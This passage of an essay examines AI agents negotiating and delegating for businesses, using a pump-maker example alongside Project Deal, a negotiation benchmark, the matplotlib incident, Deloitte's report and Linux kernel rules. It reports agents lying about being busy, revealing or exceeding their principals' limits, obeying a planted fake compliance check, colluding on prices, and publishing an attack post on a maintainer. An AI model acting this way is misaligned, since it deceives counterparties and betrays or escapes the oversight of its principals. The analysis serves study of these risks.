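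Opus got people better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the gaps were roughly 13% and 12%. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose whom to deal with, so some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding better opportunities.

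The foundry probably wouldn't see gaps this large. The price of a casting depends on metal, energy and what other foundries charge, while the value of a broken bike is uncertain, which leaves plenty of room to haggle. But even 1% of a 195,000-euro order is 1,950 euros, and a large buyer's agent could gain that much from each of hundreds of suppliers.

### Why people didn't notice

The employees were about equally happy with either model. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could also have missed a real preference for Opus.

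Anthropic showed the employees their results from all four markets before asking them to rank the results, without revealing which models had bargained. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, is therefore not quite right that people could see the deal they got but not the deal they might have got, although that is true of most real markets. Many employees may have cared more about getting the right item than about saving three dollars.

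The foundry cares a great deal about the price, but it will see only one deal. If its agent accepts 38 euros a casting when a better agent would have got 39, the order will still look profitable, and the foundry's accounts won't show the 5,000 euros it missed.

### Is the model or the instruction more important?

If a company could make any model bargain well by writing better instructions, the other side would learn little from the model's name. But in Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices set by the employees behind them. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

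In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees at six offices sent agents to trade books. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference to how well an agent negotiated than the instructions did.

Other evidence suggests that the software and instructions around a model can matter a good deal, as they did for the two ChatGPT-based buyers that Herold and colleagues tested. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) found that adding one set of instructions to the model Qwen3.5-9B cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. The foundry would therefore learn something useful about Marta from the name of Marta's model, but a vendor could sell two very different buyers that use the same model.

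*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, also found large differences between models when AI agents bargained on behalf of shoppers and merchants. Some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. A foundry might welcome a buyer's agent that overspends, but the customer could later dispute the order. Checking the agent's authority would protect the foundry better than knowing its model, because a signing limit would stop the order whichever model made the mistake.

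### Did the agents say that they were AI?

At least one of Project Deal's agents said it was AI, so the claim that they spoke as their owners and never disclosed this is only partly right. One employee, Mikaela, let her agent buy a present for itself. The agent told the seller's agent that "my human" had allowed the purchase and identified itself as Claude. It bought 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude".

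Other agents spoke as if they were people. One played a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its owner had asked, and advertised a painting as "an original piece I made myself". Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with its owner's dog, apologised for a slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online instead of acting as an AI agent.

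Nobody was deceived about the AI, since every employee knew that agents were doing the trading. The invented house move is more worrying for a business. Suppose Marta falsely explains a late answer by saying that the pump maker is moving to a bigger factory. The foundry's agent might predict larger orders and offer a discount to win them. Labelling Marta as an AI would not correct the mistake. The foundry needs true statements about the pump maker, whether a person or software is negotiating for it.

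### Agents that give away their limits

An agent can also tell the other side too much. Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench measures how faithfully an agent serves its principal. Its scenarios cover consumer and private dealings, such as refunds, hospital bills and bicycle sales, so none is quite like the castings order.

The agent receives a limit it must never go past and a range of offers that need the principal's approval. It also holds private facts, such as a deadline, that would help the other side. A fixed script plays the counterparty, so every model faces the same opponent. If the agent reveals its limit, the script offers exactly that amount and never improves on it. In 30% of situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through.

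Liu ran 17 models through 1,435 such negotiations each. They reached 13,755 agreements, and in 48% of these the agent had broken at least one duty to its principal by exceeding the limit, acting without a required approval or revealing something confidential. An agreement is therefore poor evidence that an agent represented its principal faithfully, but it is some evidence, because the models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful.

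Many of these failures would not show in the final contract. All but one of the models revealed their principal's limit more often than they exceeded it. Suppose Marta writes that the pump maker can't go above 40 euros per unit. The foundry's agent would have taken 39 but now insists on 40, and Marta accepts. The order is within the limit, so it looks fine to the head of purchasing, who has overpaid by 5,000 euros.

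The models differed enormously, and in more than one way:

| Model | Revealed the principal's limit | Obeyed an instruction hidden in a message | Got the right outcome without breaking a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2% | 25% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32% | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 57% | 30% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 80% | 40% | 6% |

The second column of percentages covers only the negotiations in which the script sent a hidden instruction. A simple rule-based program that did not reveal confidential information and asked before acting scored 92% on the last measure, so the task was feasible.

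These figures probably overstate the risk with the best current agents. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, not the strongest commercial ones, and turned their step-by-step reasoning off or set it low. The script was also deliberately ruthless, whereas Liu notes that today's AI negotiators often fail to exploit a known limit.

### Should Marta name its model?

The argument from unequal skill is that a company facing a much stronger negotiator should have a chance to protect itself. If the foundry knew that Marta ran on a top model and its own agent on a cheap one, it could put the sales manager back in charge, pay for a better agent or ask for sealed bids, where skill at haggling matters much less. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses auctions as a fair way for agents to allocate resources.

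But nobody requires the pump maker to warn suppliers that its human buyer is unusually good, and the foundry is free to hire a good negotiator too. In Project Deal, the people with Haiku would also have learned more from a report on their own agent than from the name of the other one. The foundry's vendor is best placed to provide such a report, because it knows which model it supplied, can test that model against others, and is being paid by the foundry.

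A model's name might also help the foundry predict how Marta will behave. If the foundry knew that Marta ran on Claude, for example, it could read *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's public description of the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. But Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the document, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The document also wouldn't include the pump maker's own instructions to Marta.

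The strongest objection to naming the model is that it helps people who want to manipulate the agent. If Marta ran on a model that revealed its limit in 80% of Liu's tests, a foundry that knew this could ask Marta the most the pump maker would pay. If the model tended to follow hidden instructions, a dishonest supplier could put one in its quotation. The supplier could also download the same model and try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon until one worked.

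Agents can attempt such attacks themselves. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as job contracts and leases, and ifeng's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) reports one such attempt among them.

Hiding which model an agent uses is only a partial defence. In one of Liu's examples, the counterparty's message contains a fake compliance check addressed to AI agents in general, and the agent hands over its client's passport number and address. The attacker didn't need to know which model it was dealing with. A pump maker that relies on hiding Marta's model would do better to keep the limit where the model can't access it, as some agent credential designs do with the signing key.

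Still, naming the model helps an attacker prepare and does little for an honest foundry. A foundry with twenty employees is unlikely to follow benchmarks of negotiating agents, while a large company could keep a file on every popular model. A general duty to name the model would therefore tend to favour large companies, which already have better agents. The name would also go out of date whenever a vendor switched models, possibly in the middle of a negotiation.

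A foundry with a particular reason to know the model's name can ask for it in the contract and promise to keep it confidential.

### When both agents run on the same model

Two agents that run on the same model can have the same weakness. Marta and the foundry's agent may misread an ambiguous delivery clause in the same way and agree on it without any sign of trouble. Two people, or two different models, might be more likely to discover that they disagree.

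The better evidence is about prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures and collusion in groups of Claude agents. According to Huxiu's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research, agents with the same underlying model made very similar decisions and could keep prices up by reacting to public signals, without talking to each other.

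Here the pump maker is the one at risk. Suppose Marta asks three foundries for quotes, and all three use sales agents built on the same model. They quote 41.90, 42 and 42.10 euros. The pump maker might conclude that 42 euros is the market price, when the agents have actually learned not to undercut one another. If the pump maker knew about the shared model, it could ask a fourth foundry for a quote.

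Knowing the model wouldn't catch every such case. Baronchelli cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing algorithms learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes in harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. A competition authority investigating high casting prices would want to see both the models and the instructions. It could get them from the companies' records, so agents wouldn't have to announce them to rivals and customers.

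### When one vendor serves both companies

Sharing a vendor is more serious than sharing a model. If the pump maker and the foundry each rent the same model separately, neither agent should be able to see the other's instructions. But if one negotiation vendor runs both agents, its systems hold both the pump maker's maximum of 40 euros and the foundry's minimum, say 37.

The vendor may also earn more from one result than from another. If it takes 20% of whatever the pump maker saves below 40 euros, a price of 38 instead of 39 saves the pump maker another 5,000 euros and earns the vendor 1,000 more. If it charges a fee for each completed deal, it gains whenever both companies sign, even if one of them would have been wiser to walk away. The vendor could favor buyers without rigging any particular negotiation, by spending more effort on improving its buyers' agents than its sellers'.

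A human broker who acts for both buyer and seller normally needs the informed consent of both. There is a good case for expecting the same of a vendor that supplies both sides' agents, whatever one thinks of AI. The pump maker and the foundry can't protect themselves by asking good questions, because neither knows who supplies the other's agent and only the vendor knows that it supplies both.

This disclosure should go to people at the two companies who can decide what to do about it. Telling Marta that the other agent has the same vendor is of little use if Marta has no instructions for that situation. Each company could ask for written assurance that the vendor keeps the two companies' limits separate, or have a person negotiate instead.

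Some companies might be happy to share a vendor. If the pump maker and the foundry were negotiating a discount for earlier payment, a service that knew what each could accept could immediately suggest 30 cents a casting, without revealing either company's position to the other. The vendor would then be more of a mediator than a negotiator, and both companies should know which they have hired.

### Notices written for agents

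EU consumer law requires online shops to tell people certain things before they buy, including the seller's identity and the total price. A person who shops through an agent may never see the page, so one proposal would require shops to also provide this information in a form agents can read. Contracts between businesses have fewer compulsory notices, but companies could use the same approach for the facts they want from each other.

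Agents can read forty pages of terms in seconds, so a seller could no longer count on the buyer to stop reading before the surcharge clause. This partly answers the American Arbitration Association's worry about terms designed for human readers.

But ordinary prose is a risky way to inform an agent. The fake compliance check in Liu's test looked like an official notice that an agent might expect to obey. If a law led agents to look for compulsory notices, attackers would write more fake ones. Baronchelli also cites experiments by Laurito and colleagues, in which AI assistants tended to prefer products described by a language model to those described by people. A seller could use a "notice" to advertise in whatever style worked best on agents.

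Fixed data fields would reduce both problems. For the castings, the foundry's agent might send these:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Seller | The foundry and its company registration number |
| Price | 39 euros per casting, before tax |
| Delivery | 18 April, at the foundry's gate |
| Made by | A subcontractor in another country |
| Needs a person's signature | Any order above 150,000 euros |
| Vendor also serves the buyer | Yes |

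Marta's software could then record each entry as data without following it as an instruction. It could also compare the same fields across twenty foundries. The entries might still be false, so the pump maker would need credentials to back the important ones and a right to cancel if the foundry had lied.

A fact can reach the agent without reaching anyone who cares about it. The pump maker's engineers might have refused castings from an unknown subcontractor, but Marta won't stop the order unless somebody has told it that they would object. In Project Swap, Anthropic asked employees to rank ten books and compared each ranking with the one their agent had worked out from a five-minute chat. The agents put 61% of the pairs in the right order, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would get 50%. Anthropic concluded that the market fell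 short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their owners, rather than because they traded badly.

A notice that goes only to an agent could leave the pump maker worse off than no notice at all. Agency law generally treats what an agent learns on the job as known to its principal, and a court might well do the same with software. The foundry could then argue that it had disclosed the subcontractor, even though nobody at the pump maker knew. A sensible rule would let the buyer mark a few fields that a person must see, and would stop the seller from relying on a disclosure in those fields until that person had confirmed it.

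### How hard should an agent bargain?

Even if two agents exchange every fact they should, their developers still have to decide how the agents should treat the other side. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this. According to ifeng's account, the company wanted to know how lawyers pursue a client's interests while still reaching a fair result. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without overriding the counterparty's interests. The report relies on unnamed people who know about the work, and Anthropic declined to comment.

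Those people said Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, including how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. Anthropic had also explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which resembles the mandates in the credential designs.

Choosing the right amount of suspicion is difficult. In Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, as Huxiu summarises them, more sceptical agents dismissed correct objections, while more open ones were easier to manipulate. Marta faces the same choice when the foundry's agent writes that metal prices rose last week. Marta will overpay if it believes everything, but may lose a good supplier over a real price rise if it believes nothing. A link to a published metal index would let Marta check the claim, which is better than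 relying on any general level of trust.

Lawyers are a reasonable model for honesty, since they can keep a client's secrets but generally can't lie to the other side. They are less helpful as a model for fairness, because a lawyer doesn't usually owe the other side a good price, and the other side often has its own lawyer. The foundry's agent may be much weaker than Marta, and perhaps nobody at the foundry knows it.

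An agent that is fair to the other side can also leave its principal worse off. In Project Swap, according to ifeng, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their owners wanted less, so that everyone would get one. That is pleasant in a book swap among colleagues, but if Marta paid 39.50 euros a casting instead of 39 to leave the foundry a decent margin, the pump maker would lose 2,500 euros. It might accept that loss for a supplier it wants to keep, but its vendor should tell it about the habit before Marta starts work.

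## Does undisclosed delegation weaken accountability and oversight?

Before Marta starts work, the pump maker should also find out whether Marta may hand work to other companies. In the castings order, Marta passes the freight booking to a logistics company's agent, and nobody in the purchasing department hears about it. That does no harm if the lorry arrives on time with the right papers. If it doesn't, the silence can cause three separate problems:

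- Whoever suffers the loss can't find out which company is responsible.
- The responsible company didn't know that someone else was doing the work, so it couldn't supervise them.
- A reviewer makes the wrong checks because the work looks human.

All three tend to go under the name of accountability, but a remedy for one can leave the others exactly as they were.

### Who answers for a sub-agent

The law has long restricted delegation by agents, because a principal who picks a buyer for her judgement doesn't want a stranger's judgement instead. But under the reasoning in *Eldridge v. Holway*, an Illinois case from 1857, the restriction applies only where the substitution could harm the principal's interests. Many tasks turn out the same whoever does them, and an agent would find it very inconvenient to do them all in person.

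Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The American Law Institute also makes the appointing agent responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. California's code, reproduced in Justia's *2005 California Civil Code Sections 2349-2351* (2005), is more specific. Unless the principal forbids it, an agent may delegate in four cases:

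- The task is purely mechanical.
- The agent can't lawfully do the task, but the sub-agent can.
- Local custom allows agents to delegate such tasks.
- The principal has specially authorised it.

The list was still in force in December 2025, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349*. Booking a lorry probably qualifies by custom, since companies hire hauliers all the time. Filing customs papers might qualify because it can require a licence that the buyer doesn't have. Choosing the foundry is the job the pump maker gave Marta, and it qualifies only if the pump maker agrees.

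Marta complicates this because Marta is software, and software can't legally appoint anybody. If a human broker had hired the logistics company as a sub-agent, the pump maker could hold the broker responsible for the logistics company's mistakes. With Marta, a court would probably find that the pump maker hired the logistics company directly, using software. Sub-agency in the legal sense would then begin only when the logistics company passes the load to a haulier.

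Suppose the haulier promises the foundry 600 euros for opening its gate on a Saturday, and nobody pays. If California's rules apply and the haulier counts as a sub-agent, the answer depends on whether the logistics company was allowed to bring in a haulier:

| | Delegation allowed | Delegation not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| For whom did the haulier act? | The pump maker | The logistics company |
| Can the foundry claim from the pump maker? | Yes | Probably not |
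| Can the foundry claim from the logistics company? | Probably not | Yes |

The left-hand column follows from section 2351. Under that section, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal directly, and the original agent "is not responsible to third persons" for what the sub-agent does (Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 2351* (2026)). Apparent authority could change the right-hand column if the pump maker had led the foundry to think the haulier was acting on the pump maker's behalf.

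The foundry can't tell which column it is in, because the permission is in a contract between two other companies. A notice that a haulier has taken over wouldn't be enough to tell it. The notice would also have to state that the pump maker had agreed, which a credential passed down the chain could prove.

### A wrong customs declaration

Now suppose the foundry is outside the EU and the pump maker is inside it, so somebody has to declare the castings at the border. The logistics company's agent handles the declaration along with the freight booking. Marta has described the goods to it as "iron parts". The agent picks a product code that carries 2% duty, when the right code carries 6% (both rates are invented). On goods worth 195,000 euros, the pump maker pays 3,900 euros instead of 11,700.

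A year later the customs office notices and bills the pump maker, the importer named on the declaration. The table compares what each party knew on the day of the declaration with what it would have known if agents had to tell both sides whenever they passed work on.

| Party | Without disclosure of delegation | With disclosure of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Customs office | The importer's name and the product code | Also that an outside company's agent chose the code |
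| Pump maker's finance department | How much duty it paid | Also whom to ask about the code |
| Pump maker's head of purchasing | That the castings were on their way | That another company would declare them, and on what description |
| Logistics company | That a routine booking went through | Also who at the pump maker could confirm the code |
| Foundry | That a lorry came | Also who was filing the papers, so it could send the code it uses itself |

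The customs office can easily tell who must pay, because the pump maker owes the missing 7,800 euros in both columns. The pump maker can't recover that money from the logistics company, since it owed the duty all along. It could try to recover a penalty, but the logistics company would reply that "iron parts" was too vague a description, and Marta's records would then matter a great deal.

Disclosure could shorten the time the mistake lasts. If the pump maker orders the same castings every month, a year of wrong declarations leaves it with a bill for 93,600 euros. If the head of purchasing had known in the first week that a stranger's software was choosing the code, she could have asked an engineer for the right one.

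She might also have ignored the message. A purchasing department that gets forty notices a day about sub-agents taking over tasks will soon stop reading them. Marta should therefore report only the delegations that could cost significant money or that send information outside the company. That includes customs papers, which meet both conditions, but usually not the choice of driver.

### What "How to Count AIs" adds

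The customs chain is short and consists of companies with addresses. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a longer chain that includes AI agents. Someone lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models and an AI-powered network-mapping service. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The records point to an agent that nobody claims, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

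Arbel and colleagues say the law first needs "thin identity", which means tying every action by an AI to a human principal. They compare it with the rules that make banks check who their customers are. A court has to know whose agent acted before it can ask whether anyone was careless, though thin identity alone doesn't establish who was at fault.

They also expect people to resist it, because anyone who uses or builds an agent risks being liable for what it does and so would prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

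For most business dealings, thin identity is less demanding than the story suggests. If the logistics company's agent had split the customs work among three of its own short-lived sub-agents, the pump maker would need only the logistics company's name, not which sub-agent picked the code. Tracing gets hard when the sub-agents belong to different companies, because blaming the wrong sub-agent then means suing the wrong company.

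Arbel and colleagues think that liability needs more than this. The human principal may be abroad, bankrupt, dead or impossible to find. Even when none of this is true, she often couldn't have prevented the harm, because she can't fully predict how an agent will interpret its task, and there would be little point in having one if she watched every step. They compare this with a shop worker who goes on a killing spree. A legal system that could punish only the employer would be perverse, because the worker could have prevented the killings by not committing them.

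One proposal is for the law to act on AI agents directly, for example by taking their assets. This requires "thick identity", the sorting of agents into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. Otherwise penalties fall on the wrong agent. If Anna is always punished for what her identical twin Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishment won't deter Betty.

They propose the "A-corp", a company with human owners and AI managers that could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate traceable to the owners. They argue that the AI managers would have good reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since a mistake could lose the A-corp the money and computing power it needs. On this account, each surviving A-corp would in time behave like a single agent that responds to fines.

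This seems far too elaborate for a freight booking. The agent that chose the wrong code may exist for one afternoon and own nothing, so it has nothing to forfeit. The logistics company can rewrite its instructions or replace it, which gives the company more control than an employer has over a worker. A-corps could also leave suppliers worse off. Their human owners could face liability where they could reasonably have averted the harm, but a pump maker might buy through an A-corp that holds 1,000 euros and say that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The argument for acting on agents directly is stronger when they run for months with large budgets and little supervision.

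Their point about bankrupt and distant principals also applies to ordinary orders. Knowing the principal's true name is of limited use to the foundry if the principal is a company with no assets in a country where suing costs more than the castings. A deposit would protect the foundry better.

### The matplotlib dispute

In one incident in open-source software, people knew that an agent was AI but not whose it was. Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and companies rely on it heavily. Strangers propose changes, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which to accept.

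In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) noted that the change was clearly AI-generated, and the account's profile suggested a link to OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published a long post accusing him of "gatekeeping", 404 Media reported.

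In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explained that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, partly to limit the burden on its volunteers. His team had reserved this task for beginners to learn from, and had spent longer describing it than doing it would have taken. An agent that does the task in minutes defeats that purpose, even if its code is perfect. Shambaugh could apply the right rule because he knew the contributor was an AI.

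But Shambaugh had nobody to complain to. He wrote that such attacks were possible with "zero traceability". The operator eventually came forward, but only anonymously, and Shambaugh reports that they left the agent running for six days after the attack. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so even a provider that wanted to help would have had only part of the record of what the agent did.

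The operator also claimed not to have read the post before it went up. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". More disclosure to the operator would hardly have helped, even though this looks like the second problem, a responsible person who doesn't know what is happening. The agent was already sending reports and keeping a public blog, but the operator had chosen not to supervise it.

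We have only the operator's word for most of this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. If the operator had been named, somebody could have asked them for the logs.

When the news site Ars Technica covered the dispute, it attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh thinks the system worked in this case, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect. He wants rules on identifying AI, operators' liability and tracing who owns an agent. His own case suggests that tracing the owner is the most urgent, since he already knew that the agent was AI.

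### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In the Deloitte case, by contrast, the client knew which firm was responsible but apparently did not know that AI had done part of the work.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm in December 2024 for about 440,000 Australian dollars and published the firm's 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that some of the academic papers it cited didn't exist, and alerted journalists (Newsday (2025)). The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

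The department put a corrected version online on a Friday in early October, before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the new version deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. It also disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used the generative AI system Azure OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. A departmental spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte refunded just over 97,000 dollars. That is about 22% of the contract.

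Naming the principal would have achieved nothing, since Deloitte's name was already on the contract. The failure was in the review of the report. Someone who reviews a consultant's report normally concentrates on the argument, because consultants rarely invent court judgments. A reviewer who knew that a language model had helped to write it would have good reason to look up every reference, which is tedious but not difficult. Rudge, an outsider, did much the same after the department had published the report.

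Disclosure might not have prevented this. The department might have noted the use of AI and filed the report anyway, and Deloitte could have checked the references itself. The case also involves consultants using a tool rather than an agent handing work to another agent. Still, the department had to explain a report it had published without knowing how Deloitte produced it, and it would have been in the same position if an undisclosed sub-agent had done the work.

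In November 2025, Fortune reported that a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada also appeared to contain fabricated research.

### What the Linux kernel asks its contributors

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have debated this kind of failure at length. A flaw in the kernel can affect a huge number of companies. The debate intensified in 2025, when the developer Sasha Levin gave a talk about a patch (a proposed change) that he had made with a language model. According to LWN, the maintainer who had accepted the patch was surprised to learn how it was made.

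At a summit later that year, the maintainers settled on three principles, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). A human must answer for every patch, purely machine-generated patches are unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. Written rules followed with Linux 7.0 in 2026. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution's legal origin, and requires a person to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility. The rules also asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model version.

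A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, explains why reviewers want to know whether a tool helped produce a patch. Tools can produce far more patches than before, while the number of people who can review them stays small. A maintainer who knows where a patch came from can ask for extra tests, read it more closely, put it at the back of the queue or reject it. Contributors should say which parts the tool wrote and how they tested them. This is much more useful than "made with AI" because the reviewer then knows where to look.

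The tag itself lasted only months. In July 2026, the developer Jonathan Corbet recalled that the model was recorded so maintainers could find all the affected code if a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or if a model turned out to produce a certain kind of security flaw. He didn't know whether this would ever prove useful. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, thought the model's name gave reviewers little information and gave software companies free advertising. He proposed the simpler "Assisted-by: LLM", so that reviewers would still know to take care.

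Jeff Layton wanted to drop the tag because not everybody used it and nobody could say clearly what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that people should be made to follow the rule, and that he only wanted a signal that someone had used an LLM.

In August, Kroah-Hartman adopted a much stricter rule for the kernel's drivers/staging area, rejecting all patches written by language models except fixes for confirmed security holes (*В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи*, 2026). He keeps easy tasks there for beginners to practise on, much as matplotlib does. He warned that maintainers might treat hiding a patch's origin as an attempt to deceive them.

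In October, the maintainers agreed to abolish the tag for the kernel as a whole. According to the LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of in the changelog that stays with the code. Headlines such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore slightly overstate the change.

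The tag had both warned reviewers and left a record for later investigators. After the change, a reviewer who reads the cover letter still gets the warning in time to act on it, but someone who investigates a flaw three years later will have a harder time because the code's history won't show whether a model wrote it. LPAR, a blog hostile to the decision, makes this complaint. A company that builds its purchasing software on Linux has the same problem, since it receives the code and its history but probably never reads the cover letters.

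The maintainers seem to have decided that an incomplete permanent record wasn't worth the trouble. That decision is defensible while a named human signs every patch, but it would be much less defensible if agents could contribute under their own names.

### The case for holding the contractor responsible

People have long passed on work without telling the customer. The foundry doesn't ask whether the pump maker's bookkeepers are employees or an outside firm, and the pump maker rarely knows who drives the lorry. This is tolerable because the company that signed the contract answers for the result. A company that has to pay for every mistake, whoever or whatever made it, has good reason to choose careful subcontractors and check their work.

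On this view, disclosure of delegation is mostly paperwork. The logistics company knows far more than the pump maker about which software can fill in a customs form. If the logistics company has to pay for wrong codes, it can decide whether to use an agent, a clerk or both, and nobody has to define AI. *Moffatt*, the Air Canada chatbot case, is consistent with this view, and the Deloitte case supports it. An invented court judgment is a defect whether a consultant or a model invented it, and the government got money back even though it had no right to be told about AI.

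But the contractor pays only for mistakes that somebody finds. If Rudge had not read the references, Deloitte would presumably have kept the full fee. The refund also covered only part of the price, and it would have been poor compensation if the department had based a bad policy on the report. Freight contracts also often limit what the logistics company has to pay, so the pump maker could still have to pay a large customs penalty.

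Some harm is also hard to put right with money. Suppose the logistics company's agent sends the pump maker's confidential drawings to a customs firm's agent, and that firm also works for a competitor. If the competitor learns what is in the drawings, damages won't undo that, so the pump maker needs to know about the delegation before the drawings are sent. Strict responsibility also doesn't help where there is no contractor. A stranger who submits a matplotlib patch isn't paid for it, and open-source licences usually exclude any warranty, so maintainers have to rely on knowing what they are reviewing.

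### When a notice shifts the blame

Disclosure can also help the party responsible for the work avoid blame. Suppose the logistics company adds the line "Prepared with the help of AI. Please check before use" to its customs paperwork. The pump maker hired the logistics company because its own clerk doesn't know the product codes, so the clerk can't do the check. When the customs bill arrives, the logistics company points out that it told the pump maker to check, leaving the pump maker with the risk of errors in work it paid for.

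The law already lets some disclosures shift liability. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who names her principal is normally not liable on the contract. California's section 2351 similarly protects an agent from liability to third parties for the acts of an authorized subagent. If the pump maker signs a form that lets the logistics company use any subcontractor, the foundry may lose its claim against the logistics company for what the subcontractor does. The pump maker may think the form is only a notice, without realizing that signing it gives a permission that changes who is liable.

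Whether an AI disclosure is fair depends on what the recipient can do with it, because a disclosure to someone who can't act on it mainly protects the sender. A kernel maintainer who reads that a model wrote a function can test it or refuse it. A customs clerk doesn't have time to do either, and a driver who learns from his phone that an AI planned his route can do even less.

The kernel's rules avoid this fairly well. Contributors must disclose the tool and still take full responsibility for the code, including being able to explain and defend it. Companies could adopt the same rule by stating in their contracts that a notice about AI or a subcontractor doesn't reduce the sender's liability. The logistics company would then have no reason to send warnings just to protect itself, and the ones it did send would be more likely to contain useful information.

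### Which remedy solves which problem

| Remedy | Can the injured party find who is responsible? | Does the responsible company know who is doing the work? | Does the reviewer make the right checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the principal | Yes, if the name is true | No | No |
| Making the contractor pay for all mistakes | Only if its name is known | Not directly, but it has a reason to find out | No, but the contractor may check more itself |
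| A notice that AI did the work | No | No | Yes, if it reaches someone who can act on it |
| Telling one's own principal about each important delegation | Not by itself | Yes, if somebody reads it | Sometimes |
| A lasting record of which agent did what | Yes, afterwards | Afterwards | No, it comes too late |

Naming the principal would have helped Shambaugh a great deal, but it would not have helped the Australian government. The AI notice in the European Commission's Guidelines could prompt the right checks, but not for a report or customs form that a person has properly reviewed and sent.

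Outside regulation reaches the middle column least. Rules about what Marta tells the foundry won't help the pump maker's own purchasing department find out that a stranger's software is filling in its customs forms, so the pump maker has to ask for that information itself. The simplest way is to have Marta's software hold back any drawing, delivery address or customs job until a person has approved the company that will receive it.

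## Do agents disclose in practice, and can silence be caught?

The pump maker can check what Marta did because it can keep Marta's records, but the foundry sees only the messages. If nobody outside the pump maker can tell that Marta is an AI, only honest companies will obey a duty to disclose and give up whatever they might have gained by keeping quiet.

### What 30 agent products do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of products. It covers 30 widely used agents, selected from 95 candidates: 13 platforms for automating business work, 12 chat applications with tools and five browser agents. The researchers collected 45 facts about each agent from public documents as of 31 December 2025, then gave the developers four weeks to correct them. Only four developers sent substantive comments.

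For 21 of the 30, the team found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. The business platforms generally leave that decision to their customers. If the pump maker had built Marta on one of them, Marta would probably tell the foundry it is AI only if someone in purchasing had set it up to do so.

Agents that visit websites vary more:

- Seven of the 30 publish a stable user-agent string and the internet addresses they use, so a website can recognise them.
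- Six send a string like that of the Chrome browser from a home or local internet address, which makes them look like ordinary visitors.
- One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests cryptographically.

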